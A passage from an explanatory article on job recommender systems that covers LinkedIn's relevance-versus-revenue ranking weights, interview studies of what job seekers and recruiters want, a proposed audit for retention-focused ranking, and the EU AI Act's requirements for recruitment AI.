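On a commercial platform, one of the aims is the platform's own income. Pourbabaee, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off Relevance and Revenue in the Jobs Marketplace*, describe how LinkedIn handles this in its auction for promoted jobs. The ranking score combines two quantities:

employer's part = bid × chance of a click

job seeker's part = seeker weight × estimated relevance

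The seeker weight is the amount of money LinkedIn treats one more unit of relevance as worth. If the weight is too low, employers who bid a lot can push poorly matched jobs to the top.

To set the weight, the researchers assumed that

relevance = *z* × (seeker weight)^α

where *z* differs between groups of job seekers and α is between 0 and 1, so each further increase in the weight helps less. They estimated α from an experiment that raised the weight for some groups and lowered it for others. If α were 0.2, for example, raising relevance by 10 percent would take a weight about 61 percent higher.

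LinkedIn then tested personalized weights in job search. Average and median relevance both rose, and relevance varied less between job seekers. Short-term revenue did not fall. So under the old weights, job seekers had been getting less relevant results than LinkedIn could have shown them without losing short-term revenue.

The trade-off did appear in simulations of two ways to order a list of jobs. The usual way gives each job one average score and sorts by it. The alternative scores each job in each position and looks for the order with the highest total. Suppose job X scores 10 in first place and 8 in second, while job Y scores 9 and 3. X has the higher average, so sorting puts it first, for a total of 13. Putting Y first gives 17. In the simulations, sorting earned more revenue but gave less relevant lists than the alternative.

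These simulations used randomly drawn bids and relevance scores, so they show that the trade-off can occur but not how large it is on LinkedIn. Relevance is LinkedIn's own estimate of fit, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone got a better job.

Pourbabaee and colleagues also propose an algorithm that would choose the weights to maximize long-run gains. It would account for job seekers becoming less active when results are poor, and for employers then posting fewer jobs. Job seekers' interests would count only as far as they affect those gains. People with few other places to look for work might stay active despite poor results, and improving their results would then add little to the gains.

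### What people ask for

Interviews with users can show which aims a formula leaves out. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal and recommends candidates to its own recruiters. The interviewees were 10 recruiters, 16 other employees, 9 job seekers and 5 employers. Most of them were therefore company staff, and Kaya also works at Jobindex.

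Nearly everyone wanted qualifications to come first, but people differed on what else mattered. Several job seekers said that fairness included hearing why an employer had turned them down. One recruiter thought it unfair to waste candidates' time on jobs they wouldn't get an interview for, which is an argument for including the chance of success in the score. Two sales managers wanted small firms to reach the same qualified candidates as well-known ones.

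Some employers' wishes should get no weight. Jobindex staff described customers who didn't want applicants close to retirement, or women with small children. A platform that balanced everyone's stated preferences would help employers discriminate.

Participants in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) wanted explanations of their real chance of selection and how to improve it. In *Finding the Magic Sauce* (2023), both recruiters and job seekers doubted that current tools could assess candidates correctly and fairly, and worried about losing human contact.

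Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, interviewed two job seekers, two recruiters and two company representatives. The job seekers wanted short texts with pay, travel distance and basic requirements at the top. The recruiters wanted to check each match themselves against the résumé and the vacancy, and the company representatives preferred diagrams.

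But giving people the explanations they ask for may not help them choose better. *Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) had 30 people do a selection task twice, once with real explanations and once with random ones. The real explanations did not make their decisions significantly faster or more accurate. With ten people from each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and participants were choosing for imaginary job seekers and employers. The result is still a good reason to test features that people ask for.

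None of this work provides much evidence about how people would weigh finding a job quickly against finding one that lasts, so a platform would have to ask them.

### Measuring value apart from behavior

The quickest way to ask people is to have them rate vacancies when they see them, as the French field tests did. People can also rate jobs they don't apply for. But ratings depend on how the jobs are presented as well as on the jobs themselves. In the 2022 test, some participants also saw matching scores, and average ratings for all five rankings were lower when scores were shown. For the ranking based on stated criteria, the drop was 0.28 points out of 10, which is more than the 0.24 points by which the best ranking beat it. A platform that compares two lists by their ratings therefore has to show both in exactly the same way.

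Ratings also can't cover what people learn only on the job, such as how the manager treats them, so the platform has to ask workers after they are hired. It could ask whether they would take the job again and what they would probably be doing otherwise. The second question would help identify jobs like vacancy C, where people stay because they have no other choice.

Surveys are too expensive to send to everyone, so researchers have looked for ways to combine a rare but reliable signal with plentiful behavioral data. In 2021, Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt proposed one such method and tried it on Twitter. It treats value as a hidden variable that affects many kinds of behavior. The designer must define "value" and then pick an anchor, an action that gives strong evidence about it. On Twitter, they used clicks on "see less often" as a sign that a user did not value a tweet. The model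 then estimates how much evidence a like, a reply or a click gives about value.

On a job platform, the anchor could be a worker's answer to "Would you take this job again?" Suppose 80 percent of surveyed workers who stayed 90 days say yes, compared with 30 percent of those who left earlier. The platform would then know that an early departure usually, but not always, signals a bad job. It would have to repeat the survey regularly, since a ranking that favors jobs like C would weaken the link between staying and being satisfied.

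Milli and other researchers asked Twitter users about tweets in their feeds. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking chose to those in a chronological feed. Job platforms could compare two lists of vacancies in the same way.

### An audit that could change the objective

Ute and colleagues believe their four-week test on Wantedly is among the first online experiments with retention-focused ranking on a real two-sided job platform, so auditors have few established practices to follow. The plan below uses methods that have each worked separately.

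The audit would begin with vacancies that two objectives rank differently, because the rest can't show which objective is better. Such vacancies are easy to find in France, where the one with the highest predicted chance of a hire ranked 2,027th on average by stated criteria, and the best one by stated criteria ranked 4,403rd by predicted hiring. The auditor would show each job seeker a list from each objective, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which they prefer. If 55 percent of all job seekers prefer the lists from one objective, a sample of about 780 has an 80 percent chance of detecting that majority.

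The auditor would also follow a random sample of hires for a year, including those who leave. With 1,000 hires, the estimated share still in the job would be accurate to about 3 percentage points. Non-response is a bigger problem than sample size. If 600 of the 1,000 answer and 420 of them would take the job again, the true share of all 1,000 who would do so could be anywhere from 42 to 82 percent. Paying people to answer and phoning those who don't is better than surveying more people.

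These interviews show what the jobs are like, but comparing only the people hired under each ranking would be misleading. The platform should keep a randomly chosen group, perhaps 5 percent of users, on the old ranking for the whole period and compare lasting jobs per user between the two groups. If the new ranking is clearly better before the audit ends, everyone should get it.

An average gain can hide losses for some users. If 90 percent of users gain 1 lasting job per 1,000 people and the other 10 percent lose 5, the average still rises by 0.4. The auditor should therefore report results by age, sex, caring responsibilities, disability, pay level and time out of work. Age should be included because, in Kaya and Bogers' survey of 246 job seekers, 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and age was the reason they suspected most often. Caring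 responsibilities should be included because rankings that use predicted tenure may put carers lower. With ten separate groups, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a significant difference by luck, so the auditor should confirm any loss in a second sample.

Finally, the platform should publish in advance which results would make it change the objective. Otherwise, a team that dislikes the results can find a reason to keep the current objective. The thresholds below are examples.

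| Result | Change agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| At least 55% prefer the list that gives more weight to pay and hours | Raise those weights |
| The new ranking produces fewer lasting jobs per user | Return to the old ranking |
| Fewer than half of an employer's hires would take the job again | Rank that employer's vacancies lower |
| One group of workers loses lasting jobs, and a second sample confirms it | Withdraw the new ranking for that group until it is fixed |

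People might prefer one list of recommendations even though those who used the other are later happier in their jobs. That later satisfaction should usually count for more, because workers know more about a job after a year in it than they did from the advertisement. But if the two lists lead to equally good jobs, the platform has no reason to overrule people's preference.

Someone independent should draw the samples and keep the answers, because a platform that sells places on its lists has an interest in the outcome. It's easiest to start with public employment services, since they don't depend on employers' bids and some already work with researchers. Bied and colleagues, for example, listed both French field tests in a public registry of experiments.

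### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. It covers software that places targeted job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates, so it clearly applies to systems that rank candidates for recruiters. Kaya and Bogers also count recommending vacancies to job seekers as high-risk.

Companies that supply these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and technical documentation, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers that use the systems will have to assign trained staff to oversee them.

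These duties do not apply until December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The EU moved the date back from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the delay leaves the duties on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system has applied since August 2026, which matters for recruitment chatbots. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the amendment mainly gave the EU more time.

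The Act lets a company choose what its recommender optimizes, such as clicks, applications or hires, as long as the company meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV requires the company's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimize for and how relevant its different parameters are. The company has to keep this documentation available for the authorities but doesn't have to publish it, so job seekers may never learn what the ranking they see is meant to achieve.
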